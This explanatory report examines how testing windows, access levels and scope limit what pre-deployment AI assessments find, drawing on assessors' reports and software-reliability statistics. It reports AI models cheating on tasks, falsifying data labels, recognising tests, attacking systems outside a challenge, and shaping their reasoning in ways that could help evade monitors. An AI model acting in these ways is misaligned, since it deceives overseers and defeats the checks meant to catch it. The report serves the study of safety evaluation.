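# How time limits and scope shape what pre-deployment AI assessments find

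## What a pre-deployment assessment is and what limits it

In a pre-deployment assessment, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model examines it before release, often together with outside bodies. The assessors look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. They also look for weak safeguards and for bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deception. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system no more than a year behind the state of the art.

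A pre-deployment assessment consists of many separate tests, each a single measurement. Its findings are the distinct flaws, abilities or behaviours that the assessors report. Problems still get through, sometimes because the assessors run out of time, sometimes because the agreement they work under keeps them from looking in the right place, and sometimes because the developer releases the model even though the assessors found the problem. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart unless they know how much work the assessors did and what they had agreed to examine, and developers often disclose only part of that.

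### The assessors and the system card

Developers do most of the testing themselves. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its testing to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. When the developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a long document that describes the tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, cyber attack, responses to harmful requests, and the model's conduct as an agent, when it takes actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. On biology, Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones, and it released the model with the same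 expanded safeguards as two earlier models.

Outside assessors are people or organizations that are not part of the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government institutes, are two of the main ones. UK AISI's early results from May 2024 covered five models' usefulness in cyber attacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, ability to act on their own, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Among the nonprofits, METR measures how much models can do without human help, especially in software and AI research, and Apollo Research concentrates on deception. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies supply the model access and the tokens, which are the word fragments developers use to measure model usage.

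### One assessment, from checkpoint to report

In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, and published a dated log. METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of the model from training, on 4 November. On 5 November it got a connection that also showed the model's written reasoning, and it sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training could have taught the model to hide what it can do. It received a second checkpoint on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most important questions on 10 November, and METR learned on 11 November that the second checkpoint would count as the final one. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have distorted results from that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November and published on 19 November.

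METR describes this as a two-week evaluation. But apart from passages about the early checkpoint, every result in the report dates from after the bug notice, which came two days before the draft.

The main test used 170 software tasks for which METR had estimates of how long a skilled person needs. The model attempted all of them, and METR fitted a curve to the success rates to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "50 percent time horizon" was estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. An automated monitor screened 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. Staff read those and confirmed cheating in 14, and scoring the 14 as failures lowered the estimate by about an hour. Staff also read failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding those tasks would have raised the estimate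 to 3 hours 28 minutes.

Some of METR's checks were incomplete. It looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and hoped to cover all its main runs in future. It also tried OpenAI's own harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test, but could not run it on quite the same tasks. METR concluded that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of surviving on its own outside human control, but this conclusion rested partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified.

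### Four measures of duration

The two weeks in METR's account are an assessment window, the calendar period in which an assessor can use the model before release. The window contains fewer working days: there were nine weekdays from the first checkpoint to the draft, and only three of them, counting both ends, fell on or after the day of the bug notice. Person-hours also depend on how many people work on those days. The number of test attempts and the computing used for them are separate from person-hours, because a computer can run tests all weekend while nobody reads the output. Person-hours, attempts and computing all measure effort, the work that assessors do inside the window.

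Public statements mostly give the length of the access window rather than the time spent testing. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collects such statements and warns that access seven days before a launch does not mean seven days of evaluation. One example is CAISI's one-week window for a Claude model, which included "at least 2–3 days" of attack testing.

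An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two teams of four people each get a model for exactly one week, starting at nine o'clock on a Monday, and both spend the first day setting up. One attempt at a task uses 5 million tokens, roughly the budget beyond which METR saw only modest gains. Team A has the final checkpoint from the start and may use a million tokens a minute, enough for 12 attempts an hour. Team B shares the same allowance equally with three other assessors, which leaves it 3 attempts an hour. On Thursday morning the developer replaces Team B's checkpoint, so its earlier results no longer count.

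| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar window | 7 days | 7 days |
| Working days on the final checkpoint, after set-up | 4 | 2 |
| Person-hours on those days | 128 | 64 |
| Attempts on the final checkpoint | 1,728 | 288 |

Both teams can truthfully report a week of access, though A has made six times as many attempts. With 170 tasks, A can try each one ten times, while B can try each one once and repeat some. If every attempt used the full 32 million tokens that METR allowed, A could make 270 attempts and B only 45, too few to try every task once. If a draft were due by five on Friday, B would have time for only 96 of the attempts that use fewer tokens, down from 288.

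Team B's problems are ordinary. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who often share a single connection with a usage cap and soon hit the limit. METR's own log includes late checkpoints and repeated runs.

Assessments also depend on work done before the access window opens. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results (METR, 2026). To do so, it would have needed more hard tasks ready to use. Extra days of access would have helped only if staff had spent them writing tasks.

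### The parts of scope

The scope of an assessment is the set of agreed limits on what it covers. It has several parts, and if any one of them is narrow, assessors can miss a problem no matter how long they work.

One part is the target, the exact thing under examination. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. A way around Fable's safeguards is therefore a finding about Fable, whereas a measurement of what the underlying model can do is relevant to both. The version matters too. METR's published observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, about seven weeks before the release, and METR (2026) notes that its fuller report on Anthropic calls the snapshot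 it tested "Model 3 Early". Brundage and colleagues want the target to be the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the developer's own systems even if it never reaches the public.

Scope also determines which risks assessors examine. Brundage and colleagues sort these into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour of the system, information security (theft of the model, for example), and social effects such as addiction to AI. Few outside assessments try to cover more than a small part of this range. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not examine the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) or its compliance with Anthropic's own risk thresholds. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR did not assess sabotage by an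 AI inside the developer's laboratory, which it had covered for the previous model, partly because a convincing answer might have needed much closer collaboration with OpenAI.

Assessments also differ in their methods. Anthropic assessed biological risk in Claude Mythos Preview using attack testing by experts, automated tests, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and supplemented this with a small number of its own tests. This approach lets assessors cover more in a short time, but they have to trust the company's figures.

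Others learn of a finding only if the assessor is allowed to publish it. METR worked on OpenAI's models under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR (2026) says in its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that both sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. It adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the assessment as formal oversight. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so assessors "have to stay on their good side".

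### Access: the model, the information and the time

Access is the part of scope with the most developed vocabulary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Before release, an assessor may have anything from no access to the model to complete access. With black-box access, the assessor sends requests and reads the answers. This can also include access to the model's written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and the ability to train the model further on the assessor's own data. White-box access lets the assessor see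 everything that happens inside the model as it runs, along with the gradients, which show how changing the model's parameters would change its output. Each increase in access helps with elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Further training can bring out abilities that would otherwise stay hidden, and token probabilities allow a precise estimate from fewer samples. Each increase also makes it easier for someone to copy the model or reconstruct its design.

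The information a developer can share with an assessor covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. For internal test results, minimal disclosure might be only a statement that nothing the company knows contradicts the assessor's findings. Comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts of attack tests.

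They argue that assessors with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. This judgement is based on published reports and conversations with experts, not on a comparison of short and long assessments of the same model. It also assumes constant staffing, so that a longer window always means more expert hours, which may not hold when checkpoints arrive late. They also argue that one kind of access cannot replace another. For example, a black-box assessor may miss a hidden trigger planted in a model even after reading all the training data. Access to token probabilities can, however, partly make up for a short window, while extensive documentation is of little use to a team with no time to read it.

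From these pieces they build three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds white-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

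The levels distinguish kinds of model access well but barely distinguish lengths of time, because all of them assume at least 20 business days, a figure from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about time. It describes AL1 as leaving too little time to repeat or design tests, but elsewhere treats 20 days as long enough for both. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had nine weekdays before the draft, which is short enough on its own to put it below the lowest level.

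### Comparisons from computer security

People in computer security have been searching for flaws under limits of time and scope for much longer than AI assessors have. In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system hires specialists to break into it and report how they did so. The contract names the systems they may attack and usually the number of days they have.

A bug bounty is an offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw in a product. The organiser decides which products and flaws qualify, and pays for valid reports rather than for hours worked. Bounties often have no end date.

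A red team plays the part of an adversary. In computer security, it typically imitates a real attacker over an extended campaign to test whether the defenders notice. In AI, red teaming can mean almost any deliberate attempt to provoke harmful output. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the practice as usually ad hoc.

These practices are useful comparisons because they involve roughly the same kind of work over different lengths of time, from a few days under contract to years of open invitation, and because organisers count what people find. But AI models differ from ordinary software in ways that limit the comparison.

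An AI model's outputs are partly random. A flaw in an ordinary program can usually be triggered again by repeating the same steps, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a safety test from an industry consortium, lists this variation among its sources of uncertainty. If a harmful request succeeds one time in ten, an assessor who makes ten independent attempts has about a 35 percent chance of never seeing it succeed.

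There is also no agreed list of flaws. Software engineers have public catalogues of known vulnerabilities and common scales for their severity, but AI assessors must often decide for themselves what counts as a flaw. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the cheating runs were excluded. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

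The hardest difference to allow for is that a model, unlike a faulty line of code, may behave differently when it can tell a test from ordinary use. This ability is called evaluation awareness. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably recognise METR's tasks as tests fairly easily. A year later, Anthropic searched the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that such awareness had shaped a concrete choice, and its scoring marked them in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness affected behaviour, or even whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

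## How much time outside assessors have had

From September 2024 to September 2026, outside assessors typically had three days to three weeks with a model before its release, judging by published figures. These figures come from developers' system cards and assessors' reports. They follow no common standard, since some are in days of access, some in days of testing, and one in working days.

miclchen collected most of the figures in the table below. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for that list. miclchen then spot-checked and corrected it, and advises anyone who needs verified information to go to the original documents. Two rows come directly from system cards: UK AISI's time with Claude Opus 4.6 is in Anthropic's card for that model, and Apollo's time with GPT-6 Astra is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio, which appears once, is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic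 biological risks.

| Release | Model | Assessor | Stated time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | |
| Apr 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks | |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | 17 |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than a week | At most 5 (UK AISI) |
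| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | 9 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | 3 days | |

The last column shows the number of weekdays from the first known date to the last, ignoring public holidays, and is blank where there are no dates to count from. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI's system card (15 days) and METR's report (three weeks), and may cover different parts of the work.

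GPT-5 has the longest window in the table. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access until the day before release, it had 20 weekdays, the minimum in the EU's code of practice, but miclchen could not establish whether it did. All the other windows are shorter than that minimum.

Some earlier models had much longer testing periods, but these are hard to compare with the rest. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release, but did not say how long each expert had the model. Red teamers began working with a series of GPT-4o snapshots in early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch. Both periods cover a whole programme of testing, much of it on unfinished versions, whereas most rows in the table describe one organisation's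 work on a model close to release. Google DeepMind said only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case of an assessor running short of time is Apollo's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, in which Apollo reached no conclusion. Apollo received an early checkpoint of the model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second one the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. That left eight weekdays between the second checkpoint and the launch, and according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest.

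In preliminary testing for alignment risk, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. This made its good behaviour hard to interpret, since a badly aligned model that recognised the test might have behaved just as well. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. The summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card says not to treat Apollo's testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

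More time on the same tests would probably not have helped, since the model would have kept recognising them. Apollo needed time to design different tests. It is unclear from the summary how long that would have taken or whether Apollo asked for an extension.

UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of the same model and did report results. It asked a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and it seems to have had tasks ready from its audits of earlier Claude models. It found no sabotage. The model refused to help with safety research in 26 percent of interactions, compared with about 60 percent for two predecessors.

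UK AISI's results on evaluation awareness differed considerably from Apollo's. In UK AISI's tests, the model mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for the two earlier models. But when shown two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, more often than either predecessor. The two assessors used different tasks, so their results do not conflict. They suggest that how often a model mentions being tested depends heavily on the set-up, and an assessor with three days can try only a few set-ups.

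UK AISI listed several limits of its assessment. The model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. The institute had also tried a limited number of sabotage scenarios, and more time could have allowed it to try more. It had not tested other routes to harm, which were outside the question it had set itself.

Anthropic's own staff were short of time too. They used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own measurements. It considered the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because Anthropic may have looked for those goals partly with the same software.

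### GPT-6 Astra

Seven months later, Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. For two of those days, it could run many tests at once and see the model's written reasoning. It tested the model in six simulated environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage.

In one of these, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In 20,000 control runs where the prompt explained the harm false labels would cause, Astra falsified nothing. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16 percent chance of seeing Astra falsify labels even once, so fast access made up for some of the missing time.

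Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41 percent of samples at the second-highest reported reasoning setting and in 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, citing both this awareness and the limited testing time. It had taken a similar position on Claude Opus 4.6, but without publishing numbers.

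UK AISI also tested Astra for what OpenAI calls a limited amount of time, without saying how long. One subject was monitorability, which is how well a monitoring system can catch the model misbehaving by reading its reasoning and watching its actions. UK AISI completed four tests that did not involve the model acting as an agent. In one of them, Astra followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93 percent of samples, up from 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This skill could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. UK AISI could not complete its agentic tests, so it could not say whether Astra would evade monitors in practice. OpenAI's own tests had already found that Astra could sometimes do so when told to, and the unfinished tests would have provided an independent check on that weakness.

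Another UK AISI investigation was still running when OpenAI published the system card. The institute had built a new test that gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge and a simulated internet that appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. UK AISI had not yet worked out how far this explained the attacks, and therefore how much they reveal about Astra's behaviour on real systems.

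### Missing checks with other causes

Some gaps in outside testing have little to do with how long the assessor has. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for most harmful requests of a given kind. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem and its own outside red teamers confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that UK AISI was unable to verify the final version. More time helps here only if the assessor still has access after the developer makes its last changes.

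UK AISI had no time to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute but gave access to similar American organisations. It was the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. UK officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The British government said publicly in response that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had recently tested GPT-6 Astra.

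Anthropic had not explained the decision when ITPro published its article. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company had paused some external cyber evaluations after a security incident. It adds that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even while that model was restricted to selected American organisations, which makes the different treatment of Mythos 5.1 harder to explain.

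### Testers' accounts of time pressure

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), says that the Financial Times drew on eight people familiar with the matter. It also says that staff and groups assessing the models had recently had only days, and that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the new pace reckless. Asked about the story soon afterwards, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks and deciding on safeguards.

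The documented access times partly support this account. Before the article appeared, METR had six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5, and the six months for GPT-4 roughly match OpenAI's recruitment of experts from August 2022. However, the shorter schedule did not apply equally to everyone, since METR had worked on o3 and o4-mini for at least 15 days when it published its report on them on 16 April, five days after the article.

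Some testers made similar complaints to Axios in July 2026, saying they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also said that shared, capped connections left them unable to run large tests before release. Axios does not name the testers who reported having less time or specify which models they meant. Lawrence Chan attributed short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to assessors' dependence on the companies' goodwill.

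Preparing hard tests before an assessment window opens can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the assessment company EquiStamp, told Axios that his firm had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that to do this responsibly, the firm would have to buy information about each vulnerability for $50,000 to $100,000.

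### Whether windows have become shorter

The table does not show a steady decline. The median is one week both for the five windows up to and including GPT-5 and for the eight after it. The size and direction of the change depend on the starting point. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the stated time falls from three weeks to three days in 13 months. If the comparison starts a year earlier, with o1-preview, the windows get longer before they get shorter. The decline would look much steeper if the months that testers had with GPT-4 and GPT-4o were treated as comparable.

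The assessors also changed over the period. The three windows of two weeks or more were all METR's, for OpenAI models released in 2025. The two shortest were UK AISI's and Apollo's, in 2026. Following one assessor with one developer is more informative, but it leaves very few cases. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks, then fell to two. UK AISI had at most five weekdays with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. CAISI had one week with each of the two Opus models. UK AISI's figures are the best evidence of a recent reduction, but there are only three of them.

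The same amount of time may also cover less than it used to, because tests of stronger models can take longer. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The model succeeded after 29 hours against a build that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The 41 hours would fill more than half of a three-day window, though an assessor could run other tests at the same time.

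The biggest problem with the record is how much is missing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes work by five named outside organisations and four unnamed red-teaming firms, but gives a testing period only for Apollo. The table covers six of the 12 evaluation reports that METR lists as made in partnership with developers since March 2023, and omits the two most recent, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It is unclear which way these gaps bias the record, because an assessor who felt rushed has a reason to state the testing period as a caveat, and a developer that allowed plenty of time has a reason to advertise it.

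Publication dates don't show when testing took place or whether the developer had the results in time to act on them. METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch, and its report on Claude 3.7 in April 2025, after the model's release in February.

A published number of days can be ambiguous because it may count calendar days or working days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 were calendar days, running from 2 to 9 April 2026 and including the Easter weekend. UK AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 could be either, whereas its three days with Opus 4.6 were explicitly working days. Its time halved between the two models if the eight days were calendar days, and fell by more than 60 percent if they were working days.

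Staffing is rarely reported. One exception is Microsoft's AI red team, which had more than 70 experts working on GPT-5 for several weeks, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly independent. Developers sometimes measure their own work in computing time instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That figure cannot be reliably converted into days of expert work or compared with the three days Apollo had for GPT-6 Astra.

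## Why findings slow down, and how to estimate what is left

A search for flaws usually produces many findings early and fewer later. A discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct findings against effort, therefore rises steeply and then flattens. It flattens partly because each finding leaves one fewer flaw to find, and partly because the remaining flaws tend to be harder to find. Estimating how much a three-day assessment missed requires separating these two causes, which is often impossible from the curve alone.

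### The discovery model

Suppose an AI model has a fixed set of flaws, and each flaw has a detection rate, r, which is the chance per unit of effort that the assessors find it. A flaw with a rate of 0.05 per day of work takes an average of 20 days to find. If each day is divided into k short intervals, the chance that the assessors miss a flaw is 1 − r/k in one interval and (1 − r/k)^(kT) over T days. As the intervals get shorter, the chance of missing it over T days approaches exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. At a rate of 0.05 per day, the assessors have a 37 percent chance of having missed the flaw after 20 days, because exp(−1) is about 0.37.

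The chance of having found flaw i by time T is one minus that figure. Adding up these chances for all the flaws gives the expected number of findings:

F(T) = Σ [1 − exp(−rᵢT)]

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, used this sum to describe debugging, in which a program runs until it fails and a programmer then removes the bug responsible. Miller assumed that each bug shows up at its own constant rate, independently of the others, but expected this to be only approximately true. Experiments at a NASA laboratory had produced cases where a program with two bugs failed more often than the bugs' separate failure rates would suggest.

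If all N flaws have the same rate, the sum becomes N[1 − exp(−rT)]. This curve levels off at N, and the pace of new findings is proportional to the number of flaws left. When findings arrive at a tenth of their original pace, the team has found 90 percent of the flaws. Software engineers call this the Jelinski–Moranda model if N is fixed and the Goel–Okumoto model if N is random. Miller showed that data from a single debugging run cannot distinguish the two models.

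*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted a version of the same curve to 11 studies of user interfaces, with the number of people in place of the number of days. In some studies ordinary users tried out the interface, and in others evaluators inspected it. If one person has a chance λ of finding an average problem, then i people together find N[1 − (1 − λ)^i] of the N problems. The mean λ was 0.31, at which five people would find about 84 percent of the problems. But λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, so five people would find between 47 and 99 percent, depending on the study.

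Some of that variation came from the evaluators' expertise. Three groups inspected the same voice-response banking system, which had 16 known problems. The fitted λ was 0.21 for people without usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. A detection rate therefore depends on the searcher as well as the flaw, and one team may find in a day what takes another team several days.

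### When flaws differ in difficulty

The equal-rate curve fitted most of the usability studies well, but it can be badly wrong when some flaws are much harder to find than others. In an invented example, an AI model has 100 flaws. A team finds each of 10 easy flaws at a rate of 0.5 a day, each of 30 medium flaws at 0.05, and each of 60 hard flaws at 0.005. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the team found every flaw at the average rate of 0.068 a day.

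| By day | Easy (of 10) | Medium (of 30) | Hard (of 60) | Total found | New per day since last row | Total with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 17 | 3.5 | 29 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 35 | 1.2 | 74 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 28.5 | 15.6 | 54 | 0.5 | 98 |

Both searches start at 6.8 findings a day. By day 20, the team with the mixed flaws finds only 0.8 a day, a fall of 88 percent. If all the flaws were equally hard to find, that fall would mean the team had found 88 of the 100. It has actually found 35, and about 90 percent of the hard flaws remain. The team would need nearly a year of daily work to find 90 flaws.

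Assessors would find about 13 of these flaws in three days of work, which is about the shortest published access window. In three working weeks, about the longest, they would find about 30, a little over twice as many for five times the effort.

The early results can also give a false idea of the total number of flaws. The team has found 17 flaws by day 5 and 25 by day 10. An assessor who fitted the equal-rate curve to those two numbers would conclude that the model had only 30 flaws, but the team reaches that number around day 15.

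In real software, rates probably vary more smoothly than in three groups. Miller worked out the discovery curves for several patterns of rates. When there are enough very rare flaws, findings grow with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of effort eventually adds about the same number. With still more rare flaws, the curve follows a power law. If findings grow with the square root of time, for example, four times the effort finds twice as many flaws. Neither curve levels off, so both require an infinite supply of flaws, but Miller showed that such curves can approximate a program with a large, finite number.

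There is good evidence of long tails in software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the average time to the next failure, estimated with a reliability model, was 289 units. After 130 failures, the total running time was 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. Almost 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one improves the program less. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

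A team may be unable to tell which kind of curve its discoveries follow. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, compared simulated bug discoveries over 100 units of time with a straight line, on which discoveries don't slow down, and a logarithmic curve, on which they do. The straight line gave 50 expected discoveries and the logarithmic curve 47, a difference no larger than the random variation in the data. Miller had generated the data from the straight line, but could not have shown this from the data alone. Over the next 100 units, however, the straight line gives 50 more discoveries and the logarithmic curve only about 27.

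### Falling counts and remaining risk

A falling count of new findings means the team is less likely than before to find something new. The remaining risk also depends on how much harm each undiscovered flaw could do and how often it would appear in real use.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 flaws in the example are severe, and that severity has nothing to do with how hard a flaw is to find. On average, one of the severe flaws is easy, three are medium and six are hard. By day 20 the pace of new findings has fallen by 88 percent, but the team has yet to find about 65 percent of the severe flaws.

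*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) found that evaluators were more likely to notice a given major usability problem than a given minor one. If the same held for AI models, a short assessment would find a larger share of the severe flaws than of the minor ones. But outside assessors usually receive a model that its developer has already tested. Developers have good reason to fix severe flaws that are easy to find, so the severe flaws that remain may mostly be hard to find.

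Users also spend far more time with a model than testers do. The team in the example would need 200 days, on average, to find any particular hard flaw. If the public used the model as much in one day as the team could in 10,000 days, and in similar ways, people would run into each hard flaw about 50 times a day.

Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* derives an upper limit on how often the remaining flaws can cause failures. A flaw that causes failures at rate r has an exp(−rt) chance of remaining after testing time t, so it adds r × exp(−rt) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is small both for a very easy flaw, which testers have almost certainly removed, and for a very hard one, which seldom causes a failure. It is largest when r is 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. N flaws can therefore add at most N/(et),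 whatever their individual rates.

For the 100 flaws in the example, this limit is 1.8 failures a day after 20 days of testing. The actual figure is 0.8. Two thirds of it comes from the medium flaws, whose rate of 0.05 is one failure every 20 days.

The limit is useful because it requires no knowledge of the individual rates. But it requires a separate estimate of N, and it assumes that people use the system much as the testers did and that the developer fixes each flaw as soon as it is found. It also covers only how often failures happen, not how much harm they do. A flaw that appears once a year adds almost nothing to the failure rate, even if it does enormous harm.

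### Estimating the number of unseen flaws

If assessors record how many times they find each flaw, they can estimate how many remain unfound without first choosing a curve. Statisticians developed the methods for other kinds of search. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) reviews this work, starting with a count of plants in the Alps and including studies of butterflies and of how many words Shakespeare knew.

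The Good–Turing estimator, one of the best-known methods, gives an estimate of the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. It equals the number of flaws that appear in exactly one report divided by the total number of reports. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the method for codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and that Good published it in 1953.

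This works because any report, had it arrived last, would have been new only if no other report described the same flaw. The proportion of reports that meet this condition is therefore a good guide to the chance that the next one will be new.

Suppose a team files 40 reports that cover 25 distinct flaws. Fifteen flaws appear once, five appear twice and five appear three times. The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about 15 in 40, or 38 percent.

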